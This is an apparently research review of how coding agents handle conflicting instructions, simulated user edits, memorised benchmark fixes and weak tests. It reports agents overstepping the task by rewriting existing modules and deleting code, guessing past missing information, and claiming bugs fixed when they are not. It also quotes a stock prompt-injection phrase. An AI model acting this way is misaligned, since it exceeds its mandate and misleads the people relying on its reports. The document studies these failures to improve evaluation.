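Developers train models to rank text by its source. In Xu and Wu's summary, models should follow the system prompt and the user's messages ahead of anything a tool returns. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, gives tool output no authority of its own. This ranking is meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file that the agent will read.

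Instruction files count as user text in this scheme because Claude Code and Codex CLI place `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` in a user message before the task. Existing code reaches the model only as tool output, when the agent opens a file, so by source alone the instruction file outranks it. But code is evidence of how the project works rather than an injected command, and the ranking doesn't settle what to do when that evidence suggests a rule is out of date. According to Xu and Wu, Claude Code's documentation covers conflicts between two instruction files but not between a file and the code. The ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between an instruction file and a bug report, since both arrive as user messages.

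In a pilot with four conflicts and nine models, Huang, Que and colleagues (*Harness-IF*, 2026) found that models generally followed rules in system prompts, project files and user messages over rules in the descriptions of tools and skills (reusable sets of instructions). This order did not match how deep in the prompt each rule appeared. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) shuffles the order of user, tool and memory messages from trial to trial, so it can separate the effect of a message's position from that of its source.

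An agent may also appear to follow an instruction when it is only doing what it usually does. Xu and Wu avoided this problem by using each pair of conventions in both directions. In the main test by Huang and colleagues, 12 models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that went against their usual habits.

### A written rule against the existing code

Each of Xu and Wu's 40 Python projects includes a request for a new feature. Adding the feature requires four or five choices on which the instruction file and the code conflict, such as whether to use `print` or `logging`. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, using GPT-6 Sol, each worked on every project twice with these conflicts unresolved.

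The agents followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices (86.4% for Claude Code and 93.9% for Codex CLI). Claude Code followed it less than half the time in choices about money and configuration.

In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs and in no others. The pass rate therefore didn't capture most of the behaviour under study, because the tests still passed when agents only added code that didn't match the rest of the project.

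Xu and Wu reversed these choices by adding a sentence to the user's instruction file that gave the existing code priority and told agents to list every inconsistency in the final reply. With this sentence, no agent rewrote existing modules.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how agents rank sources, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code arrives as tool output. The reversal is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because the sentence addresses exactly this conflict and agents might have obeyed it whatever rank the file had. A better test would deliver the same rule as tool output.

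*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) may have come close to that test. The workspace contains a standard, `STYLE.md`, with ten rules, and existing code that breaks either four or all ten. One rule, for example, requires amounts of money in whole cents, while the code divides them as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every contested choice. They also followed it when the researchers reversed the roles, so that the standard demanded the worse practice and the code showed the better one, which means they weren't simply writing good code.

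Claude Code and Codex CLI load `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` automatically, but `STYLE.md` has neither name, so agents probably opened it with a tool, as they did the code. If so, both had the same rank as tool output, and rank can't fully explain why agents preferred the standard to the code. The task texts also seem to have told agents to reread the standard, which could have given it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading caused this preference.

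They then compared three conditions, with ten trials each, and counted how often agents chose the better form:

| What the agent has besides the code | Choices scored | Better form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that agrees with the code | 1,125 | 100% |
| No standard | 1,065 | 33% |
| A standard that demands the worse form | 1,195 | 0% |

The code showed the better form in all three conditions, but without a standard, agents copied it only a third of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated standard is better than leaving it in place. The 3,385 choices come from only 30 trials with the same ten rules, so the scores of 0% and 100% are weak evidence about other projects. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of which form was better. Few programmers would defend storing money as floating-point numbers, but function naming is largely a matter of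 taste, and a maintainer who had written the outdated naming rule would see the 0% as agents following it every time.

Zhu and colleagues score obedience in just that way. Their agents add a function to a small web service, and hidden tests accept either of two forms, such as an identifier sent as a number or as text. When all six existing functions used one form, the other form appeared in working code this often:

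| Guidance in favour of the other form | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule, with a statement that it takes priority over existing code | 59 of 60 |

In a separate experiment, all 60 runs succeeded whether the rule was in the task description or in the instruction file. In four open-source repositories, adding the rule to the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

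Existing code strongly influenced agents in this study when no rule contradicted it. When all the existing functions used the form that agents wouldn't choose by default, agents copied it in 359 of 360 runs. Zhu and colleagues' task description told agents to follow the existing conventions, which probably explains part of the gap between this result and Mohammadi and colleagues' 33%. The location of the code also mattered. Agents adopted a form 96% of the time when the three files that handled the same kind of data used it, and 4% of the time when only three files for a neighbouring kind of data did. A tester who plants contradictory code in a distant file may therefore create hardly any conflict.

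Whether an agent should follow the rule or the existing code depends on which is out of date, and the agent can't tell that from the conflict alone. Xu and Wu found an outdated rule at the software company Supabase, where a file for agents still listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19. But a team that has decided to stop storing money as floating-point numbers may write the rule first and convert the old code later. Xu and Wu's added sentence would then lead agents to keep writing the kind of code the team wants to remove. If testers don't state a priority, they have to give the agent some evidence, such as a commit history showing which source changed last.

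### A user who edits the code during the task

A conflict can also arise while the agent is working. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, analysed records of developers working with coding agents and found that the user had changed the repository in 59.0% of sessions. They then built a test in which a simulated user edits the code partway through a task, in a way that blocks the fix:

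1. Three models attempt the task, and the places that their attempts have in common show which code matters.
2. GPT 5.5 writes a plausible but mistaken edit there, seven lines long on average.
3. The researchers check that the edit doesn't fix the bug and that the reference fix fails when combined with it.
4. When the tested agent reads or changes that code, the testing software inserts the edit and sends a message from the "user" defending it. This can happen up to three times in a run.

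Of the 200 tasks, all from SWE-bench Verified, 150 have an edit that passed the whole check. For another 42, the reference fix no longer applied cleanly after the edit, so the researchers couldn't test the two together. The remaining eight had only messages.

One task comes from Django, a web framework. When a program renames a certain type of record, Django saves the change to the default database even if it belongs in another one. The simulated user added a check that skips every database except the default. GLM 5.1 correctly changed the line that saves the record but left the check in place, so the program still didn't rename records in other databases, and the run failed.

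Nine models attempted each task three times alone and three times with the user's edits, all in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Pass rate alone | Pass rate with user edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
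| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |
| Average | 74.2% | 66.5% | −7.7 |

The losses of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are small enough to be due to chance, but chance can't explain the largest losses or a fall for all nine models. A model's pass rate when working alone doesn't reliably predict how much it loses. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when working alone but eighth with the user's edits. On two benchmarks with longer tasks, the average loss was 4.9 points for SWE-bench Pro and 3.4 for DeepSWE. Those figures are much less certain, because each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks and several models solved almost none of the DeepSWE tasks even when working alone.

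### Separating the edit from the message

With four of the models, Tan and colleagues tested the message and the edit separately. These are the changes in pass rate, in points:

| What the user does | GPT 5.5 | GLM 5.1 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.7 Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends messages only | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0.0 | +3.0 | +0.9 |
| Edits the code only | −1.0 | −4.0 | −9.5 | −2.5 | −4.3 |
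| Does both | −2.0 | −1.5 | −12.0 | −3.0 | −4.6 |

The edit seems to cause most of the harm, though the evidence comes mainly from one model. Each condition had one run on each of the 200 tasks, so chance could shift a result by up to about 8 points. Only MiniMax M2.7 lost more than that.

The messages in the first row defended an edit that wasn't in the code, so the results show that they didn't distract agents much, but not whether a message persuades an agent to keep code that is there. Tan and colleagues also conclude that announcing an edit doesn't reliably help agents deal with it. Their messages both announced the edit and asked the agent to keep it, so a neutral note such as "I changed this function, please check it" might work better.

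In another comparison, the simulated user made a helpful edit that was a correct step towards the fix. The average pass rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points, whereas conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points for the same models. Interruption alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The two conditions also differ in timing and number, because the helpful edit arrived only once, after the agent had already changed the code in question. The number probably matters little, since a single conflicting edit with its message lowered the average pass rate of the four models in the table by 4.0 points, nearly as much as three conflicting edits did.

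### Is keeping the user's edit a failure?

Of about 1,800 failed runs, Tan and colleagues examined 526 in which the model failed with the user's edits on a task it had solved alone. In 63.3% of these 526 runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it had only partly corrected the problem. Some of the 526 would probably have failed without any edit. Going by the majority result of three runs, with the edits models failed 215 tasks that they had solved alone, but solved 71 that they had failed alone.

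Both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the user's code in more than 70% of their examined failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in only 17.2% and more often replaced it with a wrong fix.

There is a good case for calling a kept edit a failure. The user asked for a bug fix that the edit makes impossible, so an agent that keeps the edit and says the bug is fixed has misled the user.

But the user also told the agent to keep the edit. The first message asks the agent to build on it, and by the third, the simulated user is instructed to insist that the agent stop reverting it. A later request from the same person normally replaces an earlier one. In the Django task, the edit even included a comment explaining that it skipped the other databases because a later step would fill them in. The reason was wrong, but a careful colleague who doubted it would ask before deleting the code. SWE-Touch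 gives no credit for asking. An agent can pass by silently overriding an insistent user, but it fails if it keeps the edit and explains why the bug remains.

The runs with an edit but no message are a fairer test of whether agents notice a change, because an agent that leaves the edited code in place isn't following an explicit request to keep it. In these runs, three of the four models lost 4 points or less, and MiniMax M2.7 lost 9.5.

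In some runs, the agent also had no consistent user to defer to. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, the user's third message criticised the agent for adding a condition that the user's own edit had added. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection because they seemed to be part of a command's output. It ignored them and wrote the correct fix, but left three copies of the user's code in the file, and the run failed. That result reflects how the test delivered the messages as much as how the agent handles conflict.

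### Agents that report a conflict or ask about it

Agents differ greatly in whether they mention a conflict. Before Xu and Wu added their sentence, Claude Code named the disagreement between file and code in 79 of 80 final replies, while Codex CLI did so in 2 of 80. The agents ran unattended, so nobody could answer questions, and a clear report was the best they could offer. Reporting the conflict didn't stop Claude Code from following the file, and in one reply it described the existing code as breaking the rules. Still, a maintainer who reads such a reply can correct whichever source is wrong. With the added sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run. This shows that they can find conflicts when told to look, but not that they would report them unprompted.

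Mohammadi and colleagues measured a related behaviour by deleting values that the agent needed and could not work out. The right response is to say that the work can't go ahead. Claude Opus did so in 8 of 8 runs, Claude Fable in 6, Claude Sonnet in 2 and Claude Haiku in 1. GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did so in 8 runs, and GLM-5.2 in the scaffold opencode never did so in 6 runs. In most of the other runs, the agent guessed and carried on, and in three runs Haiku created the missing file. An agent that reports missing information may still not report contradictory information, because it can always follow one side of the contradiction. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents also seldom told the user when they ran into outdated paths.

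### Giving credit for a question

In the timeout example, `AGENTS.md` forbids editing `net/timeouts.py`, the file that contains the bug. Testers could score three things separately:

| What the agent does | Tests | Respects the rule | Tells the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the file and says nothing | Pass | No | No |
| Edits the file and reports that it broke the rule | Pass | No | Yes |
| Asks, gets permission and then edits the file | Pass | Yes | Yes |
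| Leaves the file alone and explains why | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Raises the short waits in `net/client.py` and says nothing | Fail | Yes | No |

The third row requires someone to answer the agent's question. Testers can use a simulated user who knows which instruction should take precedence and reveals it only when asked. The ordinary tests can grade the run only if the bug report takes precedence. Otherwise, testers have to check the file and the final reply.

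Some benchmarks for incomplete requests already score an agent's communication as well as its code. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent questions a simulated client before it writes any code, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy. The benchmark scores the clarification and the finished software separately. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* also rates both the quality of the conversation and the fix.

Testers also have to discourage needless questions, or an agent could score well by asking about everything. *CONTRA* (2026) allows five questions per task and reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For conflicts, recall would be the share of real conflicts that the agent asks about, and precision would be the share of its questions that concern a real conflict.

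Suppose testers run 20 tasks with conflicting instructions and 20 without, and the agent may ask one question in each. An agent that always asks has a recall of 100% but a precision of 50%, for an F1 of 67%. An agent that asks about 16 of the conflicts and raises two false alarms has a recall of 80%, a precision of 89% and an F1 of 84%. A question should count only if it names both the rule and the file it protects, because "Shall I continue?" doesn't show that the agent noticed the conflict.

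Testers should report these scores and the pass rate separately. Combining them would require deciding how many passed tests one broken rule is worth. A maintainer who forbade edits to a file for security reasons would choose a very different number from one who had forgotten the rule was there.

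## What does a changed or unchanged pass rate show about reasoning?

The pass rate alone doesn't show whether an agent understands the code or only matches surface patterns. Researchers often read a drop as a sign of surface matching, and a steady rate can likewise be mistaken for a sign of sound reasoning.

Three studies ran mini-SWE-agent on altered repositories from SWE-bench Verified and found lower average pass rates, but they interpret such drops differently. Mahmud and colleagues say that such shifts would suggest a reliance on "shallow syntactic patterns". Li and colleagues blame poor reasoning across files. Chen and colleagues, who replaced the names in each project, say the pass rate fell because the agent could no longer rely on memory. The studies made different changes, so all three could be right about their own results, but a lower pass rate alone doesn't show which of these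 causes produced it.

### Six other explanations for a drop

Before concluding that an agent relies on surface patterns, testers have to consider at least six other explanations. Each one predicts something they can check:

| Explanation | What testers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance | The drop disappears when they repeat both conditions |
| A harder task | Human programmers also do worse, and so do agents on projects they can't have seen |
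| A step or token limit | Many failed runs stop at the limit, and a higher limit restores the pass rate |
| Lost memory of the fix | The drop appears on old public tasks but not on tasks newer than the model |
| Trust in a plausible source | The same false claim does less harm when it comes from a source with less authority |
| Confusion by unnatural code | Odd rewrites lower the pass rate, but the same amount of ordinary refactoring doesn't |

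Several of these can be true at once. For example, renaming files can prevent the agent from relying on memory and also force it to read more, which uses up its steps.

### Runs that reach a limit

Li et al. and Chen et al. both stopped agents after 250 steps. With all of Chen et al.'s changes in place, DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged about 100 actions per run, up from 46. Enough of its runs could have reached the limit to explain its entire 6-point drop in pass rate.

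GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 20 actions on the altered repositories, so at most 8% of its runs could have reached 250 actions, and only if all the others had used none. The true share must be far smaller. Its pass rate fell 11.2 points, so something other than reaching 250 actions caused most of that loss.

Testers can count the runs that stopped at the limit and repeat them with a higher one. If the agent then succeeds, the perturbation made the task require more work but did not make it impossible. Whether that counts as fragility depends on the limits that the agent's users impose.

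### What models remember of SWE-bench

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and there is good evidence that models were trained on some of the tasks and their fixes. OpenAI noticed this in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2".

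In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 attempts per task to draw out details. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that one fix changed and quoted a code comment verbatim. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The same method found fewer and milder cases of recall in SWE-bench Pro, where no model produced a complete fix from memory.

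The audit shows that the models had been exposed to some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores. A model that outputs a fix during 15 rounds of questioning may still not recall it during an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence because the model recalled the parameter while solving the task.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, looked for memory in a different way. They gave models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed the fix. OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified. Its scores, read from the study's charts, were:

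| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that mention no file path or import |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The study's text gives the best score on the other projects as 53%, slightly lower than its chart shows. A model that knows a project well can often guess the right file, since a complaint about a login form probably concerns the login code. That knowledge should help about as much with newer issues from the same project, but o3 did much worse on those. This suggests that it had memorized particular tasks, although the newer issues may also have been harder to match to a file.

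In another test, Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before each place the fix changed and asked them to continue it. Depending on the model, at least one continuation matched the fix exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks. Some of these matches could be good guesses, because many fixes change only a line or two.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also reproduce public code. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents rebuild existing projects from a specification and counts the 12-token sequences their code shares with the original. The signs of memorisation were strongest in Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

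Memorisation also varies between benchmarks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' solutions with the reference solutions to its own tasks and found them too different to be copies, but cautions that this doesn't rule out memorisation.

### Lost memory or a harder task

If agents remember a task partly by its names, replacing those names should lower their pass rate on old tasks but not on new ones. If the replacement names make any repository harder to read, the pass rate should fall on both. GPT-5.4-mini solved too few new tasks to show which explanation is right.

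Chen and colleagues' cost figures for the same model are more informative:

| Tasks | Actions per run, original | Actions per run, altered | Rise in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 11.3 | 19.8 | 255% |
| 110 tasks newer than the model | 15.8 | 17.1 | 22% |

These averages include failed runs, so the small number of successes matters less. If the changes made all repositories equally hard to read, costs should have risen by similar proportions on both sets of tasks. They rose far more on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the agent could no longer use something it already knew. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the new tasks come from a different benchmark, and an agent that fails most tasks may give up at about the same point whatever the names are.

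It is also unclear whether the agent had memorized particular fixes or was just familiar with famous projects, as an experienced Django programmer would be. Chen and colleagues made the same changes to three projects from SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about repositories, which has no fixes to memorize. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score hardly changed, but the model took 43% more actions. Memorized fixes therefore can't fully explain the effect of the changes. The rest of the effect could come from familiarity with the projects or from new names that describe the code less well.

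To tell whether a drop in pass rate comes from memory of fixes or familiarity with the project, testers could use old and new issues from both a famous project and an obscure one. If memory explains the drop, the pass rate should fall only on the old issues. If familiarity explains it, the pass rate should fall on both old and new issues from the famous project.

Robustness testers could also divide one model's tasks into those it can recall and those it can't, and compare its degradation on each group. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leaked data, and it lost 14.4 points, the most of their four models. They ran the other three on all 500 tasks, so the difference could come from the model instead of the tasks. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic already screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excludes the flagged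 ones from its headline scores. Testers could keep the flagged tasks and report the degradation on them separately.

A project's popularity is easier to check but is a much rougher guide to what was in a model's training data. *The Recall Trap* (2026), which studies how to choose the code to give a model, tested whether its effects were larger in projects with more GitHub stars and found almost no relationship. But every project in SWE-bench Verified is popular, so this test can't detect memorisation that affects them all. According to the paper, the decisive control is a benchmark newer than the model's training data.

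### Trusted sources and strange code

An agent may also fail because it trusts text that testers planted. Trusting documentation that turns out to be wrong isn't bad reasoning in itself, though a careful agent would check it against the code. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) treats such misplaced trust as a separate risk and tests whether agents reject a plausible but wrong explanation in an issue and rely on evidence they can verify.

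In the timeout example, testers could put the claim that timeouts are in seconds in `AGENTS.md`, in a code comment or in an old forum post saved with the documentation. They would keep the claim and the evidence against it in `net/client.py` the same. If the pass rate fell mainly when the claim was in `AGENTS.md`, the agent would be giving weight to the source. If it fell equally in all three cases, the agent would probably be accepting any statement about the unit.

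Strange code can also cause trouble because a reader may wonder whether a condition such as `if not not ready` is part of the bug. Mahmud and colleagues' rewrites include both odd code and ordinary refactoring. Separate results for the two groups would show whether oddness caused the drop in pass rate, as long as both groups changed about the same number of lines in the same files.

Even if testers rule out all six explanations, relying on surface clues isn't always a mistake. A programmer fixing a timeout bug will also search for "timeout" and open `timeouts.py` first, so renaming that file removes a useful clue.

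Runs in which the agent never checks the clue would be better evidence of shallow matching. In the layout that Li and colleagues use, `timeouts_base.py` is a near-copy that the program never runs. An agent that edits this file and submits the change without noticing that the bug remains has chosen the file by its appearance. Counting such runs would support a specific claim about the agent's behaviour, which a lower pass rate would not do.

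### Harm that leaves the pass rate unchanged

The pass rate can stay the same even when a perturbation misleads an agent, because the agent may correct its mistake before it finishes. Suppose testers put the false comment `# returns 500 on the first attempt` in `retry_timeout`. An agent believes it, decides that the function is sound and adds a minimum wait in `net/client.py`. It then calls `retry_timeout(0)`, gets 0, removes its edit and fixes the function. Its final code is the same as that of an agent that never believed the comment.

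A perturbation can harm an agent's reasoning without lowering its pass rate if the agent remembers the fix or finds it in the issue text. An agent that can copy the fix from the issue hardly needs to understand the altered code. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from one early SWE-bench agent, which found that the issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases.

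Very easy tasks hide harm too. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a perturbation always cuts those odds in half, the visible loss depends heavily on the starting point:

| Clean pass rate | Perturbed pass rate | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point |

By this measure, an agent that loses 1 point on easy tasks is no more robust than one that loses 17 points on harder ones. Agents in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues fixed nearly every bug in all conditions, so their pass rate could reveal almost no harm. Testers can avoid this ceiling effect by including tasks that the agent solves about half the time, though results on those tasks also vary the most by chance.

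The higher costs in Mahmud and colleagues' study suggest that agents can also protect their pass rate by doing more work. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents can make up for missing clues by exploring more. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fits this pattern, as it more than doubled its actions and lost the fewest points. But the pattern is weak across models. GPT 5.1 increased its actions less than GPT-5.4-mini did, yet lost fewer points.

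### Wrong fixes that pass the tests

A pass shows only that the code satisfied the tests. In the timeout example, an agent could write this:

```python
return 1000 if attempt == 0 else attempt * 500
```

This fix passes both grading tests, because the first attempt waits 1,000 milliseconds and the fifth waits 2,000. But the second attempt still waits only 500 milliseconds, and the user asked for at least one second. A false comment such as `# only the first wait is under one second` could lead an agent to this fix without changing the pass rate.

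Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how often wrong fixes pass on SWE-bench Verified. They collected 11,041 patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. They then used GPT-5 to build stronger tests in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, and loosens any that demand details specific to the reference fix. A program then traces which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for those lines that no test has run.
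2. A model writes plausible but faulty versions of the reference fix that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is really wrong. If a wrong version also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a correct version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Agents lost 14.6 points on average. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average loss was 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

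Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. Yu and colleagues checked the new tests by hand and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that were too strict, because they required behaviour specific to the reference fix. The researchers corrected those tests and included the tasks in the 19.78% figure. Without these 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the total. Earlier work found lower rates with other methods. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites one estimate of 12.75% for a single agent and another that averages 7.8% across three systems.

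People can also disagree about which patches are wrong. In one Django task, the reference fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without the conversion. The new test rejects them because they fail when the password is a number. That is a weakness in the patches, but the issue asked for a change in how Django starts the other program, and a reader could reasonably not think of numeric passwords. OpenAI found the opposite problem in its audit, where 18.8% of the tasks had tests for behaviour the description never mentioned. Stronger tests risk adding more of these hidden requirements.

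The researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss others. Yu and colleagues put these shares at 46% and 29% in their conference slides. The timeout fix above would count as incomplete.

These errors matter to a perturbation test only if they are more common in one condition than the other. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 clean runs, and 64 of those fixes are right. On the perturbed tasks it also passes 80, but only 54 are right, because the altered code led it to write more incomplete fixes. The test would then measure no degradation even though the rate of correct fixes fell by 10 percentage points. Yu and colleagues have published their tests, so testers could use them to regrade both sets of runs, as long as the perturbation keeps the names that the tests call.

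### Are the clean tasks realistic?

The drop in pass rate also depends on the unperturbed task it is measured against. A SWE-bench task usually starts with a formal issue report, while people who use an agent in their code editor often type a short request. Epoch AI says that SWE-bench Verified mostly tests simple bugs in a few well-known projects, and that leaked data makes it doubtful whether the results carry over to private code.

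*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) tests the effect of writing benchmark issues as formal reports. The researchers analysed usage data from a popular chat-based coding agent to learn how developers phrase their requests, then rewrote benchmark issues in that style. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript tasks of another public benchmark and a private set of C# tasks.

On the public benchmarks, the original formal issues overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% compared with the realistic rewritten requests. On the private benchmark, the overstatement was about 10% to 16%. If these figures are ratios of pass rates, an agent that solves 60% of public tasks from the original issues might solve only 40% from the rewritten requests. The smaller gap on private tasks fits the idea that the original wording helps models recall public fixes, but the benchmarks also differ in language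 and content.

Short requests also tend to leave out information. Someone with the timeout bug might type "first request dies instantly, can you fix it?" and omit the one-second minimum that the hidden test requires. As with *RealSWE*, part of the drop in pass rate on rewritten requests may come from missing facts rather than writing style.

A test that starts from formal reports may also underestimate the harm from false comments or outdated files. When the report gives the exact rule and an error message, the agent has less need to rely on what it reads in the repository. With a one-line request, the same false comment might be its main clue. To check this, testers would need to try both formal and short requests on both clean and altered code, then compare how much the altered code lowers the pass rate for each kind of request.

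### Three kinds of resilience

Calling an agent "resilient" to a perturbation can mean three things. The agent may work as it would have without the change. It may act on the change, discover the mistake and still finish correctly. Or it may notice that something is wrong and tell the user. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at the others.

Here are invented results for two agents, each with 100 clean runs and 100 runs with a false comment in the code:

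| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs that passed | 90 | 90 |
| Perturbed runs that passed | 80 | 80 |
| Degradation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Perturbed runs that acted on the comment | 20 | 50 |
| Passes among runs that acted on it | 8 of 20 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Passes among runs that didn't act on it | 72 of 80 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Final replies that said the comment was false | 5 | 40 |

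Agent A acted on the misleading comment less often than Agent B, but usually failed when it did. Agent B acted on the comment in half its runs and usually recovered. Agent B also told the user about the comment eight times as often as Agent A.

The two agents would no longer degrade equally in a project where they couldn't run any code, if no misled run recovered and everything else stayed the same. Agent A would pass 72 runs, a degradation of 18 points, and Agent B would pass only 45, a degradation of 45 points.

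To fill in such a table, testers have to decide in advance what counts as acting on the comment, such as writing a minimum wait of 1 instead of 1,000. They also need to count how often the same behaviour happens without the comment, since agents in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues sometimes tried an old folder even when no instruction pointed there. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for this comparison, because agents in that study rarely gave one.

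Which agent is better depends on the work. Agent A suits a project with few tests, where mistakes are hard to discover. Agent B costs more per run because of its detours, but its replies let maintainers correct the comment before it misleads anyone else. Agent A usually leaves the comment in place without mentioning it, so the next agent or programmer to open the file will read it too.
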